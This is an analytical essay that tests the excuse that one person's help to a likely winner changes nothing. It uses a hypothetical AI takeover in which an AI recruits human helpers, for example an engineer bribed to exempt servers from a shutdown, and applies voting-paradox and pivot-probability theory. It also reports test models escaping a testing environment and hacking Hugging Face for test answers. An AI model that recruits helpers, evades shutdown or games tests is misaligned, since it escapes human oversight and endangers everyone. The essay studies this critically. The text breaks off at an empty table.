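# Pivotality and the excuse that one person's help to a stronger side changes nothing

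## The excuse and the premises it rests on

A person who helps the stronger side in a conflict, meaning the side expected to win, sometimes defends himself by saying that his help changed nothing because that side would have won without him. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are concerned with the case where the stronger side is an AI system that acts against human interests and the helper is a person who expects it to succeed.

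Suppose an engineer manages the shutdown procedure at a large data centre. He believes that an AI system running there is preparing to take power from human governments. The AI writes to him, asking him to leave one group of servers out of the procedure and promising that he and his family will be safe and rich afterwards. He would rather the AI lost, and he would refuse if he thought refusing would stop it. But he expects it to win whatever he does, so it seems to him that refusing would only lose him the reward.

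The engineer is a helper, which here means anyone whose action aids the stronger side, knowingly or not. If he accepted, he would also be a defector, meaning a helper who knowingly aids the stronger side against his own, usually for a reward.

### Human allies in writing on AI risk

Holden Karnofsky describes how such offers might arise in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He considers what would happen if AI systems tried to overthrow humanity, setting aside why they would want to. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. People could still find the main server farms and attack them or shut them down, so the AIs would want property of their own, an "AI headquarters". Human allies could get it for them by making money under the AIs' instructions,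 then renting servers and acquiring land in their own names. Since the property would officially belong to people, the authorities would find the danger hard to detect.

Karnofsky lists several ways the AIs could recruit these allies, including manipulation, deception, blackmail and genuine promises. In the promises, the AIs tell people that the AIs will probably end up in charge and that "we'll treat you better when we do". Only the promise puts someone in the engineer's position. A person whom an AI deceives does not know what he is helping, and a person whom it threatens has a different defence, duress. Karnofsky calls the appendix that holds most of this detail "necessarily speculative".

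The researcher Carl Shulman described a similar case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, with governments in place of the engineer. In his scenario, an AI that has escaped control offers advanced technology to countries that lag behind in AI, in exchange for infrastructure and labour. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answered that the AI would have plenty of arguments, among them "If you don't do it others may accept the deal". He compared the process to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which most of the fighters on the Spanish side were local people at odds with the existing rulers. The Spanish gradually subjugated these allies too.

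Some people might help an AI without being paid. The UK government noted in a 2023 discussion paper that some people regard highly advanced AI systems as natural successors to humanity. Others might act out of attachment to a chatbot they treat as a friend or partner. Someone living under an oppressor might also judge that an AI is more likely than his rulers to return a favour. The excuse does not suit a true believer, who wants his help to matter.

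All of these scenarios are hypothetical. A short search of news and research found no documented case of anyone knowingly helping a hostile AI against other people in return for a reward. The nearest report concerns an alleged delusion. According to Fortune (2026), a father has sued Google over his son's death by suicide, alleging that the son had come to believe the company's Gemini chatbot was a sentient superintelligence he had to free from captivity.

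There is also no good evidence that any present system is bound to win a conflict with humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, said that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, in which they would operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. More serious incidents followed. In July, test versions of OpenAI's models escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their test, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026), which mentioned no human accomplice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still described the evidence as being about component capabilities and did not claim that current systems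 can cause a full loss of control. It added that people could also cause one deliberately by releasing highly autonomous systems.

Unwitting help is closer to what happens now. A platform called RentAHuman lets AI agents post paid errands for people directly, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026). In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Joshua Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make him lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires freelancers to establish the company and organise its meetings. Krook examined twenty combinations of actor and scenario under existing criminal law. According to Help Net Security's summary, one leads to direct liability, nine lead to none, and ten lead to liability only if the person had a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness. A freelancer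 who did not know what his errand was for can say so, but the engineer does know and needs another excuse. People can also refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a case in which an agent used fake online identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer turned it down.

### The argument

The engineer's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

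1. My help will not change who wins.
2. What does not change the outcome gives no reason against acting and earns no blame.
3. The reward is good for me.

So I may help.

People give different grounds for premise 1, often without distinguishing them. One is that *my part is too small*. A technician who is one of ten thousand keeping the AI's servers running thinks his absence would have no effect. Another is that *the side wins anyway*. The engineer learns that the AI already controls the power grid and the army's drones, and concludes that a few more servers cannot matter. A third is that *someone else would do it*. A colleague with the same access has received the same offer and says he will take it.

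These grounds depend on different facts. A small part can still matter in a close contest, so the technician needs to know how close the contest is as well as how little he does. If the contest is already over, even a large part may not matter, as when a general hands his army to an enemy who has taken the capital. Replaceability, the claim that a willing colleague would do the work instead, can hold even if the AI needs the help, because the help need not come from this person. But it is hard to combine with the claim that the side wins anyway, because if the AI needs nobody, it makes no difference whether the colleague accepts.

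The claim that the side wins anyway also requires a forecast of what happens if the engineer refuses to help. Suppose he puts the AI's chance of winning at 90%. That figure may already assume that people like him will accept its offers. If the chance is 88% when he refuses, the AI is the heavy favourite either way, but his help still adds two percentage points. Confidence that the AI will win therefore does not prove premise 1. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he put the probability of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five. That estimate was for the future as a whole, and the probability could be much higher in a conflict already under way.

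There is also a gap between premise 1, which is about who wins, and premise 2, which is about "the outcome". A conflict has other results besides who wins. The extra servers might let the AI win a month earlier or with more deaths, or leave the survivors with less to bargain with. In any of these cases, premise 1 could be true and the conclusion still wouldn't follow. The engineer needs the stronger claim that his help changes nothing that matters.

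Premise 2 also joins a claim about rationality to a claim about wrongdoing. A pickpocket who is sure he won't be caught may be acting rationally, given what he wants, but he still wrongs the person he robs. So showing that the engineer would be foolish to refuse would not settle whether it is permissible for him to accept.

Whether helping is rational depends in turn on whose interests a person counts. Suppose the engineer's help has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the AI's victory, which would kill all eight billion people alive. A self-interested engineer would count only the added one-in-a-million risk of his own death, which he might well accept for a large payment. A public-spirited engineer would count everyone's interests equally and weigh the same payment against an expected loss of 8,000 lives, so he could refuse even if he agreed with the self-interested engineer on every fact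 about the AI.

Blame involves considerations that neither calculation covers. Many people think that someone who knowingly takes part in a wrong shares responsibility for it even if the others could have managed without him. If this idea, known as complicity, is sound, the second half of premise 2 is false as stated.

Premise 3 is less secure than it looks, since the reward is good for the engineer only if he gets it. Most of it would come after the AI had won, when he would have nothing left to offer and no court could enforce the bargain. An AI that intended to cheat him would have good reason to keep its smaller promises while people could still punish it, so its honesty before the victory is weak evidence of how it would act afterwards. Shulman made the same point about promises to whole populations, which might be true but would be difficult to verify. However, he also imagined an AI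 arguing that it would give up little by offering its helpers a better deal. This argument gives a defector who finds it persuasive a reason to believe in the reward, but no further reason to believe that his help is harmless.

### The basic terms on a committee of five

The remaining terms are easiest to define with a small committee. Suppose five people, A, B, C, D and E, jointly control the servers and vote on whether to give them to the AI. If at least three vote yes, the AI gets the servers, which are enough for it to win. The threshold is the number of helpers the stronger side needs to succeed, which here is three.

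E is pivotal, or decisive, if his choice settles which side wins, given what everyone else does. That depends on how many of the other four vote yes:

| Yes votes among A, B, C and D | Result if E votes yes | Result if E votes no | Is E pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | AI loses | AI loses | No |
| 2 | AI wins | AI loses | Yes |
| 3 or 4 | AI wins | AI wins | No |

More than one person can be pivotal at once. If the vote is three to two in favour, each of the three who voted yes could have stopped the AI by voting no. If all five vote yes, none of them is pivotal, because the AI would still have won four to one if any one of them had voted no. An outcome is overdetermined when it would have happened even if any one contributor had held back. Each of the five can truthfully say that his own vote changed nothing, although the AI would have lost if they had all voted no.

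E has to vote before he knows what the others will do, so he can only estimate his pivot probability, the chance that he will turn out to be pivotal. Suppose that each of the other four independently votes yes with probability *p*. There are six ways to pick two people out of four, so the chance that exactly two vote yes is 6 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)². If the others are as likely to vote yes as no, E's pivot probability is 37.5%. If each of them is 90% likely to vote yes, it falls to about 4.9%. It is the same if each is only 10% likely to, since one vote seldom matters on a side that is almost sure to lose.

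The marginal contribution of E's help is the amount by which it raises the AI's chance of success. If the others each have a 90% chance of voting yes, the AI wins 99.6% of the time when E votes yes and 94.8% when he votes no. The difference, about 4.9 percentage points, equals the pivot probability because E's vote doesn't influence anyone else's.

Such influence can make the marginal contribution much larger. Suppose that D always copies E, while A, B and C still vote yes 90% of the time. If E votes yes, the AI has two votes and needs only one more, which it gets 99.9% of the time. If E votes no, the AI needs all three of the others, and its chance drops to 72.9%. E's marginal contribution is now 27 percentage points, although he casts only one of the five votes. It can also fall to zero, for instance if a substitute who is certain to vote yes takes E's seat whenever E refuses, and the other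 votes stay as they were.

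## The paradox of voting and the defector's choice

A citizen who stays home on election day can say, like the engineer, that his choice changed nothing, and in a large election he is nearly always right. The economist Anthony Downs described the resulting puzzle in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Voting takes time and trouble whatever the result, but it gets the voter a better government only if his vote is decisive. A rational voter who compared the effort with the small chance of benefit would usually abstain. Yet turnout in US presidential elections has been around 52% to 62% over the past ninety years, according to *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025). Political scientists call this mismatch the paradox of voting.

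### The same sum for the voter and the defector

In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put Downs's reasoning into a formula and added a term for civic duty. On their account, a person should vote if

*pB* + *D* > *C*

In the version in *Projecting Confidence* (2021), *p* is the chance, as the voter sees it, that his vote will be decisive, and *B* is the benefit he expects if his side wins. *C* is the cost of voting, and *D* is the value he gets from the act of voting, or his sense of duty. Only *B* is multiplied by *p*, because the voter bears *C* and gets *D* whatever the result.

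Suppose a voter would be $10,000 better off under her preferred candidate and values the hour that voting takes at $20. Guage and Fu (2021), in *Asymmetric Partisan Voter Turnout Games*, put the chance of casting the decisive vote in an American presidential election at less than one in ten million. Even at one in ten million, *pB* is a tenth of a cent. If she feels no duty to vote, she should stay at home. If the satisfaction of having voted is worth $25 to her, she should go, and that would be true even if she didn't care who won.

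The defector's choice has the same form, with refusing in the place of voting. Refusing costs him the reward, *r*, and benefits him only by making the AI less likely to win. Let *m* be his marginal contribution, *L* the loss he would suffer himself if the AI won, and *D* the value he places on staying loyal for its own sake. He should refuse if

*mL* + *D* > *r*

| | Voter | Potential defector |
|---|---|---|
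| Costly choice | Voting | Refusing |
| Its cost | *C*, the time and trouble | *r*, the reward he gives up |
| Chance that it changes who wins | *p* | *m* |
| Private stake in who wins | *B* | *L* |
| Value apart from the result | *D*, civic duty | *D*, loyalty |

The value of *r* should already include a discount for the chance that the AI will not pay. Suppose the discounted reward is worth $1 million to the engineer, his help would raise the AI's chance of winning by one in a million, and he would pay $10 million to avoid what its victory would do to him. His expected loss from helping is $10, so if *D* is zero he accepts. He would still accept if his help raised the AI's chance by nine percentage points, since his expected loss would then be $900,000.

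A self-interested voter abstains for the same reason a self-interested defector takes the money. Each gains personally right away and counts only his own share of a public loss that his choice is very unlikely to affect.

Gelman (2007), in *Yes, it is rational to vote*, accepts that the probability of casting the decisive vote is tiny but multiplies it by the benefit to everyone. Suppose a voter thinks her candidate would improve life for the average American by the equivalent of $50. For 300 million people that comes to $15 billion (the essay mistakenly gives $1.5 billion), so a one-in-ten-million chance of being decisive is worth $1,500 to the public, a good return on an hour of her time. Gelman concludes that voting in a large election is rational only to the extent that voters are not selfish. He adds that surveys show people choose the candidate they think is better for the country as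 a whole.

A public-spirited engineer would do the same multiplication. If everyone alive stands to lose as much as he does, his one-in-a-million contribution costs the world an expected $80 billion, so he should refuse the $1 million. He could accept only if his contribution were below about one in 80 billion.

So a public-spirited defector needs premise 1, that his help won't change who wins, to be almost exactly true. Voting theory has such cases. Ghalme and Meir (2024), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, point out that when people vote independently and one candidate has a known lead, the pivot probability falls exponentially as the electorate grows. It falls faster than the number of people affected rises, so even an unselfish voter might as well stay at home. But this result depends on knowing the size of the lead, and a defector who is merely confident that the AI is ahead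 doesn't know how large its lead is.

### When everyone reasons the same way

Downs's argument treats *p* as fixed, although it depends on what other people do. Guage and Fu describe the regress that follows. If the argument persuaded everyone to stay at home, it would no longer be true that nobody's vote counts, because a single voter could settle the election, and voting would be worthwhile. Others would see this too, and if they all voted, *p* would fall again.

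Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal modeled this regress as a game in 1983. Two teams compete, each player either votes or abstains, and every vote costs the same. The team with more votes wins, and all its members collect the prize, including those who abstained. Suppose that each team has ten members, a vote costs 18 cents, the prize is $1 each, and team X wins ties. If nobody votes, X wins, so any member of team Y could gain a dollar for 18 cents by voting. If all twenty vote, X wins the tie, and each member of Y would have been 18 cents better off abstaining. But if all of Y's members abstain, X's members have no reason to vote either, which leads back to the case where nobody votes.

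No set of definite choices is stable here, so in equilibrium the players must decide partly by chance whether to vote. Each member of Y votes with a probability of about 53%, and each member of X with a probability of about 47%. Each player then has roughly an 18% chance of being decisive, so a vote is worth about 18 cents. That is also what it costs, so nobody gains by changing his behaviour. On average, half of the players vote.

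Palfrey and Rosenthal found that turnout in this game could be high even when the cost of voting was large. In 1985 they changed one assumption and the result disappeared. In the new version, which is closer to a real election, each player knows his own cost of voting but not the costs of others. He votes only if his cost is below a cut-off equal to his chance of being decisive times the prize.

In a large electorate this cut-off falls almost to zero. The regress would restore turnout only if very few people voted, but some people vote because they like it or find it no trouble. Even if the electorate is evenly split, ten thousand such voters leave anyone else with less than a 1% chance of facing a tie. If winning is worth $1,000 to him, his vote is worth less than $10, and he stays at home if voting would cost him $20. Meir and Ghalme note that the people who like voting or find it no trouble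 then decide the election, so a candidate whom most people oppose can be almost certain to win if more of these voters support him.

The corresponding people among potential defectors are those who lose nothing by refusing, because they don't want the reward or because they value their loyalty more. If everyone else reasons like Downs's voter, the human side can count only on them.

### What the duty term does

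Since *D* does not depend on the voter being decisive, Riker and Ordeshook's formula allows for high turnout in an electorate of any size. Critics object that, because *p* is close to zero, whether someone votes depends in nearly every case on whether *D* exceeds *C*, so the theory explains little beyond the fact that people vote when they want to. Guage and Fu add that a sense of duty does not explain why turnout in the same region varies between types of election.

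For the engineer, *D* covers anything that would make betrayal unpleasant in itself. If betrayal would trouble him so much that he wouldn't do it for less than $2 million, he refuses $1 million no matter how certain he is that the AI will win. But *D* measures only what he feels, and a man with no scruples could still have an obligation to refuse.

Arguments may also weaken the feeling. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, mention an experiment by Blais and Young, who taught randomly chosen students about the paradox of voting. Turnout fell by seven percentage points, and Blais and Young thought this was because the lesson affected the students' sense of duty. If they were right, an AI that told people their refusal was pointless might make them feel less bound to refuse, as well as changing their estimate of *m*.

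Some theorists have replaced the feeling of duty with a rule. John Harsanyi proposed that voters act as rule utilitarians, who follow whichever rule would have the best results if everyone followed it. Feddersen and Sandroni adapted the idea to elections in which people disagree about what is best. In their version, each voter follows the rule that would best serve his own side if all its supporters followed it. In a close election the rule requires many people to vote, while in a hopeless or safe one it excuses those who would find voting burdensome. A model of this kind explained nearly half of the variation in turnout in Texas referendums on liquor sales, according to Guage and Fu, although it did relatively poorly in a different comparison. This version of duty protects the engineer from the excuse less than a fixed *D* does, because he could argue that the AI's lead had released him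 from the duty.

Ferejohn and Fiorina suggested that people ignore probabilities and choose whatever limits the worst regret they might feel afterwards. On the engineer's figures, his regret would be $9 million if he accepted and his help proved decisive, and $1 million if he refused and the AI won anyway. Under this rule he should refuse, however unlikely his help is to be decisive. Critics reply that someone who followed the rule would never cross the street to the polling station, since he might be run over. The objection also applies to the engineer, who could not use the rule for this choice and ignore it in all others.

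### Tests of the pivotal-voter model

Turnout tends to be higher in small electorates and close elections, as the model predicts. Gerber and colleagues cite a review of 83 studies that came to this conclusion. But close elections also bring more campaign spending, more news coverage and more contact from the parties, any of which could raise turnout even if no voter thought about his chance of being decisive. Experiments can remove these other influences.

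Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation*, tested the 1985 game in a laboratory. According to the *Palfrey* page on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, the electorates had 3, 9, 27 or 51 members. The parties were almost equal in some elections, and in others one party had two-thirds of the voters. Each subject knew only his own cost of voting. As the theory predicts, turnout fell as the electorate grew, rose when the parties were close in size, and was higher among supporters of the smaller party.

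The amounts fitted less well, as Levine and Palfrey found less voting than predicted in small electorates and more in large ones. They could account for this by assuming that people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when little is at stake. In a large election, a person loses little by voting when abstaining would be better, so many people may make that mistake. A defector offered a million dollars has much more reason to calculate correctly.

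In *Beliefs and Voting Decisions* (2008), Duffy and Tavits asked subjects what they believed about their own votes, which the results above do not show. The subjects, students at the University of Pittsburgh, played twenty rounds of the game described above with two teams of ten. Voting cost 18 cents and winning paid $1. The instructions described voting as buying a token, to avoid bringing in ideas about civic duty. In four of the seven sessions, subjects first stated the chance that their own decision would be decisive, and earned up to ten cents for accuracy.

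Subjects put their chance of being decisive at 33% on average, while the true frequency was 14.9%. The gap narrowed with experience, but most subjects never closed it. Those who thought they were more likely to be decisive were also more likely to vote. An otherwise typical subject had an estimated 15% chance of buying a token if he was sure he would not be decisive, and a 34% chance if he was sure he would be. In theory, everyone who put their chance of being decisive above 18% should have voted, and everyone who put it lower should have abstained. In the experiment, 52% of the first group voted and 60% of the second abstained. Beliefs affected voting much less than the formula predicts.

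Before the 2010 elections for state governor, Gerber and colleagues surveyed about 6,700 voters in thirteen US states. The median voter put the chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the race at 10%. Only one of 835 contested races since 1950 had been that close. Even among voters with a master's degree or a doctorate, the median answer was 5%.

The researchers then showed each voter a real poll. One randomly chosen group saw a poll with a narrow margin, 2.3 points on average, and the other saw one with a wide margin, 16.3 points on average. Voters who saw the narrow poll expected a closer race, but official records showed they were no more likely to vote. In 2014 the team repeated the test by sending postcards to about 80,000 households. They could rule out that the close poll raised turnout by more than 0.8 percentage points compared with the other.

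That result is less decisive than its size suggests. In the published version, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) warn that the strength of the evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's beliefs. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) report the effect stated in their title, *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, but argue that earlier field experiments may have mixed up two effects, because telling a voter that a race is not close may change how he takes the encouragement to vote as well as what he believes about the race. The evidence from small elections is also mixed. *The Performance of the Pivotal Voter Model in Small-Scale Elections* returned to the Texas liquor referendums and found that the pivotal-voter model predicted turnout fairly well, but that a model of people voting to express their opinions did better.

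A theory of turnout can allow for voters overrating their chance of being decisive. In Meir and Ghalme's model, people vote when the cost of voting is below their perceived chance of being decisive, which depends on how many people they expect to vote and how close they expect the result to be. As the electorate grows, this perceived chance falls towards zero for people who expect a clear margin, but never drops below a fixed positive level for people who expect a tie.

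Suppose turnout reaches a level where the two sides are even. Everyone now thinks their vote may count, so more people want to vote. If most of the newcomers favour one side, that side pulls ahead, people lose interest and some drop out. Turnout can settle near the original level, with a large share of the population voting and the result nearly tied. But people in this model vote because they expect a close contest, so the model gives someone who expects the AI to win easily no reason to refuse to help it.

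Some evidence suggests that people prefer to join a side that is ahead. Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, found that laboratory subjects voted more often when they expected their own side to have a larger advantage, the reverse of what Levine and Palfrey observed. *On Public Opinion Polls* attributes a similar effect to subjects in a slight majority overestimating their chance of being decisive. These subjects could not change sides, so the experiments do not show that anyone would desert to an expected winner.

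### Where the comparison breaks

In an election, each person has one vote and the side with more votes wins. An AI seeking helpers may not face such a rule. It might need one engineer, three of five committee members, or some mixture of people and machines that nobody knows in advance.

Because of this, the regress in the pivotal-voter game does not arise among defectors. Voters who think their votes are useless stay at home, which makes each remaining vote matter more, whereas defectors who think their help is useless give it, which takes the AI further past its threshold. When all five committee members accept for this reason, each of them is right about his own vote. The belief that one's contribution is useless can therefore make itself true among defectors, though it undermines itself in an election. The reply that "nobody's vote counts" can't be true for everyone works against defectors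 only in special cases, such as when the AI needs everyone it approached.

Votes also have equal weight, but helpers' contributions do not. The engineer can leave a whole group of servers out of the shutdown procedure, while a technician at the same site may only be able to delay a repair. Dividing the outcome by the number of helpers would overstate the technician's contribution and understate the engineer's. The AI approached the engineer because his position is unusual. He usually knows that it is unusual, so it is harder for him than for a voter to claim that his contribution is too small to matter.

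A voter cannot prove how he voted in a secret ballot, so anyone who pays for his vote has to take his word for it. The engineer's help leaves evidence, so the AI can check whether the servers stayed on before it pays him, and colleagues who notice may follow his example or report him. His choice can influence other people's in a way that a secret vote cannot.

The nearest electoral equivalent to a defector is a voter who sells his vote to the candidate he opposes. Someone who abstains saves the same hour whichever candidate he would have supported, and he then lives under the same government as everyone else. The AI's reward goes only to people who help, and it may include protection from the result. Suppose the engineer trusts a promise that he will be spared the $10 million loss if the AI wins. If he thinks it has a 10% chance of winning, the protection is worth $1 million to him. At 90%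 it is worth $9 million. The more confident he is that the AI will win, the less his help seems to matter and the more attractive the reward becomes. A voter who stays at home saves the same hour however confident he is of the result.

The last difference is the number of people who choose. In Gelman's example, 100 million voters decide for 300 million people, or three people per voter. On a committee of five whose decision affects all eight billion people alive, there are 1.6 billion people per member. This ratio doesn't matter to a self-interested member, but it gives a public-spirited one far more reason than a voter has to find out whether his choice could be decisive.

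## The chance that one person decides the outcome

One formula gives a chance of about 1 in 14,000 that a single vote decides a national majority in an electorate the size of America's in 2004. Changing one input by half a percentage point lowers that chance to below 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. A defector who says that his help changes nothing is making the same kind of estimate, so it matters to him why the two answers differ and whether better methods exist.

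### Voters as coin tosses

The formula treats voters as people tossing coins. Suppose that *N* people vote, where *N* is an odd number, and that each tosses a fair coin to choose between two sides. The last voter is pivotal if the others, 2*j* of them, split evenly. The chance of an even split is the number of ways to pick which *j* people vote yes, divided by the number of ways in which all 2*j* could vote:

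(2*j*)! ÷ (*j*! × *j*! × 2²ʲ)

On the committee of five, *j* is 2 and the answer is 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5%. For large numbers, Stirling's approximation for factorials reduces the expression to 1 ÷ √(π*j*). Since *j* is about half of *N*,

pivot probability ≈ √(2 ÷ (π*N*))

Lionel Penrose published this result in 1946. With a million voters, it gives a chance of about 1 in 1,250 that one person decides the outcome. Barnett's *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) gives 1 in 1,250 for 500,000 voters, but the decimal in its appendix, 0.0011284, is 1 in 886.

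Each voter's chance of being pivotal in an evenly split electorate shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, so an electorate four times as large only halves it. If 10,000 people each tossed a coin to decide whether to help an AI that needed a majority of them, each would have about a 1 in 125 chance of being pivotal, which is not negligible.

The result holds only if the votes are uncorrelated, as *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) points out. Treating votes as fair coin tosses also makes the two sides equally likely to win, whereas the defector thinks one side is far ahead.

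### Jason Brennan's example

In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan imagined an election with 122,293,322 voters, the number in the 2004 presidential election. The better candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion to the public, and each voter independently has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. Brennan calculated that one more vote for her has an expected value of $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰.

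The arithmetic is correct. A tie needs about 61 million votes on each side, or 61 million pairs of opposing votes. With a fair coin, the probability of the two votes in a pair is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. With Brennan's coin it is 0.505 × 0.495, or 0.249975, which is 0.9999 times as large. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself once for each pair gives about 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁶. Multiplying this by the fair-coin chance of a tie, 1 in 14,000, and then by $33 billion gives Brennan's figure.

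As Barnett points out, changing the 50.5% to exactly 50% raises the expected value of the vote to more than a million dollars. The model is this sensitive because independent tosses average out. With this many voters, a candidate's share typically deviates by less than 0.005 percentage points, so a lead of half a point is about 110 times the typical deviation. In the model, the trailing candidate therefore has less than a 1 in 10²⁶⁵² chance of winning or tying, which Barnett likens to 442 one-in-a-million events in a row.

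Real candidates who poll at 49.5% often win. A scandal or a recession can move millions of votes in the same direction, and a pollster who misses one kind of voter misses many of them. These errors don't shrink as the electorate grows. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) compares them with the random variation there would be if each voter tossed a coin. Even in a US state with only 160,000 voters, coin tossing would move the result by about 0.13 percentage points, while the state-level errors in the paper's forecasts were about 3 points.

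In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, Ord calls the mistake begging the question, because Brennan in effect assumes that the election will be close but not tied and then calculates that a tie is very unlikely. Ord also mentions a case that, under the model, should not happen even once in the lifetime of the universe. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had almost 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in the province of Nunawading.

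Brennan defended his method in *On the Probability of Being Decisive*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He wrote that most papers on the subject used the coin-toss model, and that he had not seen Gelman explain what was wrong with them. But the 1998 article had already said that the data did not support the model's assumption about variability. Brennan also wrote that his case against a duty to vote did not depend on these numbers.

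In his post, Ord also considers extremely close counts, where there are counting errors and judges or officials may end up settling the result. He replies that a vote can still improve a candidate's chance of getting a recount, winning one or avoiding one. The vote has a small effect at many different margins instead of a large effect at one, and the total is about the same. Similarly, if an AI needed roughly a certain number of servers, with no exact threshold, each group of servers would shift the odds a little without deciding the outcome on its own.

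### Estimates from forecasts

Gelman, King and Boscardin replaced the coin with an election forecast that accounts for forecast error. Their forecast for 1992 put the Democratic share of the national vote at 51.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. This implies about a 6.9% chance of a share between 49.5% and 50.5%. With 92 million voters, that band contains 920,000 possible vote totals. They are all about equally likely, so the chance of any one of them, including an exact tie, is about 1 in 13.3 million.

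One vote decides an American presidential election only if it breaks a tie in a state whose electoral votes decide the winner. A week before the 2008 election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the chances of these two events and estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote mattered most. For 2024, Neyman, in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, estimated a 1 in 3 million chance for a voter in Pennsylvania.

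Forecast error also limits how high the pivot probability can be. Gelman, King and Boscardin doubted that anyone could forecast a real election with a standard error below two percentage points. If so, the chance of being decisive is never more than about 20/*N*. For a million voters that is 1 in 50,000, far below the 1 in 1,250 chance if each voter tossed a fair coin. Past results support the lower figures. Of the 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, only six had a margin of fewer than ten votes. From such counts, they estimated that one vote would be decisive in about 1 in 41,000 House elections.

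In one-sided contests the chance can be much smaller than 1/*N*. The forecaster pakremp repeated the 2008 calculation for 2016 and found chances ranging from 1 in 1 million in New Hampshire and Colorado to 1 in 30 billion in Oklahoma. California had a 61% chance of being critical to the national result, but if it was critical, the chance of a tie there was only 1 in 4 billion. An engineer who thinks the AI will almost certainly win is more like a voter in California than one in New Hampshire.

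### Barnett's lower bound

Nobody has a tested forecasting model for a conflict between humanity and an AI. Barnett's method does without one. It gives a minimum for the pivot probability that depends on the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, together with two assumptions about how the votes might fall:

- **Partial Unimodality.** The favourite is at least as likely to get exactly half of the other people's votes as to get any particular smaller share.
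- **Narrow Upsets.** If the favourite fails to win a majority, there is at least a 50% chance that she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent.

Barnett defends Partial Unimodality by noting that results closer to a projection are normally more likely. A favourite's projected share is above 50%, so a result of 50% is normally more likely than one of 45% or 30%. For Narrow Upsets, he looked at US Senate races from 2010 to 2018. The poll leader lost twelve races, eleven of them by less than ten points.

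His proof is easiest to follow with one million other voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance of winning:

1. The favourite has at least a 10% chance of failing to win a majority.
2. By Narrow Upsets, at least half of that chance belongs to results in which she gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. Such a result therefore has a probability of at least 5%.
3. About 50,000 different vote totals lie in that range, and one of them is the exact tie.
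4. By Partial Unimodality, the tie is at least as likely as any of the other totals. Its probability is therefore at least 5% ÷ 50,000, or one in a million.

For an underdog with any chance *u*, the range from 45% to 50% has a probability of at least *u*/2 and contains about *N*/20 totals. Dividing one by the other gives

pivot probability ≥ 10*u*/*N*

An even contest gives at least 5/*N*, and a contest in which the underdog has a 10% chance gives at least 1/*N*.

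Barnett uses this to defend voting by public-spirited people. He assumes a coin toss would settle a tie, so a vote that turns a tie into a victory is worth half the difference between winning and losing. If the better candidate's victory would benefit *N* citizens by an average of *b* each, the total benefit is *bN*. If the chance of being decisive is at least 1/*N*, the expected public benefit of one vote is at least *b*/2, whatever the size of the electorate. Voting is then worthwhile whenever the average citizen stands to gain more than twice what the voter gives up by voting. In Brennan's example, Barnett puts the value of a vote at $134.92 or more.

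### Ord's simpler bound

Ord independently worked out a similar argument. He assumes only that a graph of the probability of each vote share has a single peak.

Wherever that peak is, it can't be on both sides of 50%. On the side without it, results become more likely, or at least no less likely, as they approach a tie. That side represents a victory for either the favourite or the underdog, so its total probability is at least *u*. It contains about *N*/2 possible totals. The tie would be least likely if all of these totals were equally likely, and its probability would then be *u* ÷ (*N*/2). So

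pivot probability ≥ 2*u*/*N*

This is a fifth of Barnett's minimum, because Ord does not assume that upsets are usually narrow. For larger majorities, where one side needs a share *m* of the votes, Ord gives a minimum of *u*/(*mN*). If an AI needed two-thirds of its potential helpers, each would therefore have a pivot probability of at least 1.5*u*/*N*.

Ord points out that the argument applies to a person's own degrees of belief as well as to a forecasting model's output. Someone who gives the underdog a 10% chance must, to be consistent, believe that he has at least a 1 in 5*N* chance of being decisive. Unless he expects more than one peak, a defector can't accept that humanity might win while insisting that his own choice has no chance of changing the outcome.

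### The bounds when the AI is the favourite

Suppose 10,000 people, including the engineer, each control an equal share of what the AI needs. The AI wins if it gets more than half of the shares, and its victory would harm all eight billion people alive. The engineer thinks humanity has a 1% chance of winning.

When *u* is 0.01, Barnett's minimum is 0.1/*N*, or 1 in 100,000. Multiply that by eight billion people, and by one half because a tie counts as half a win, and the engineer's decision to help harms an expected 40,000 people. This assumes that refusing means abstaining. If he has to put his share on one side or the other, as the members of the committee of five do, the figure is 80,000.

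| Humanity's chance of winning | Barnett's minimum pivot probability | Expected number harmed | Ord's minimum pivot probability | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
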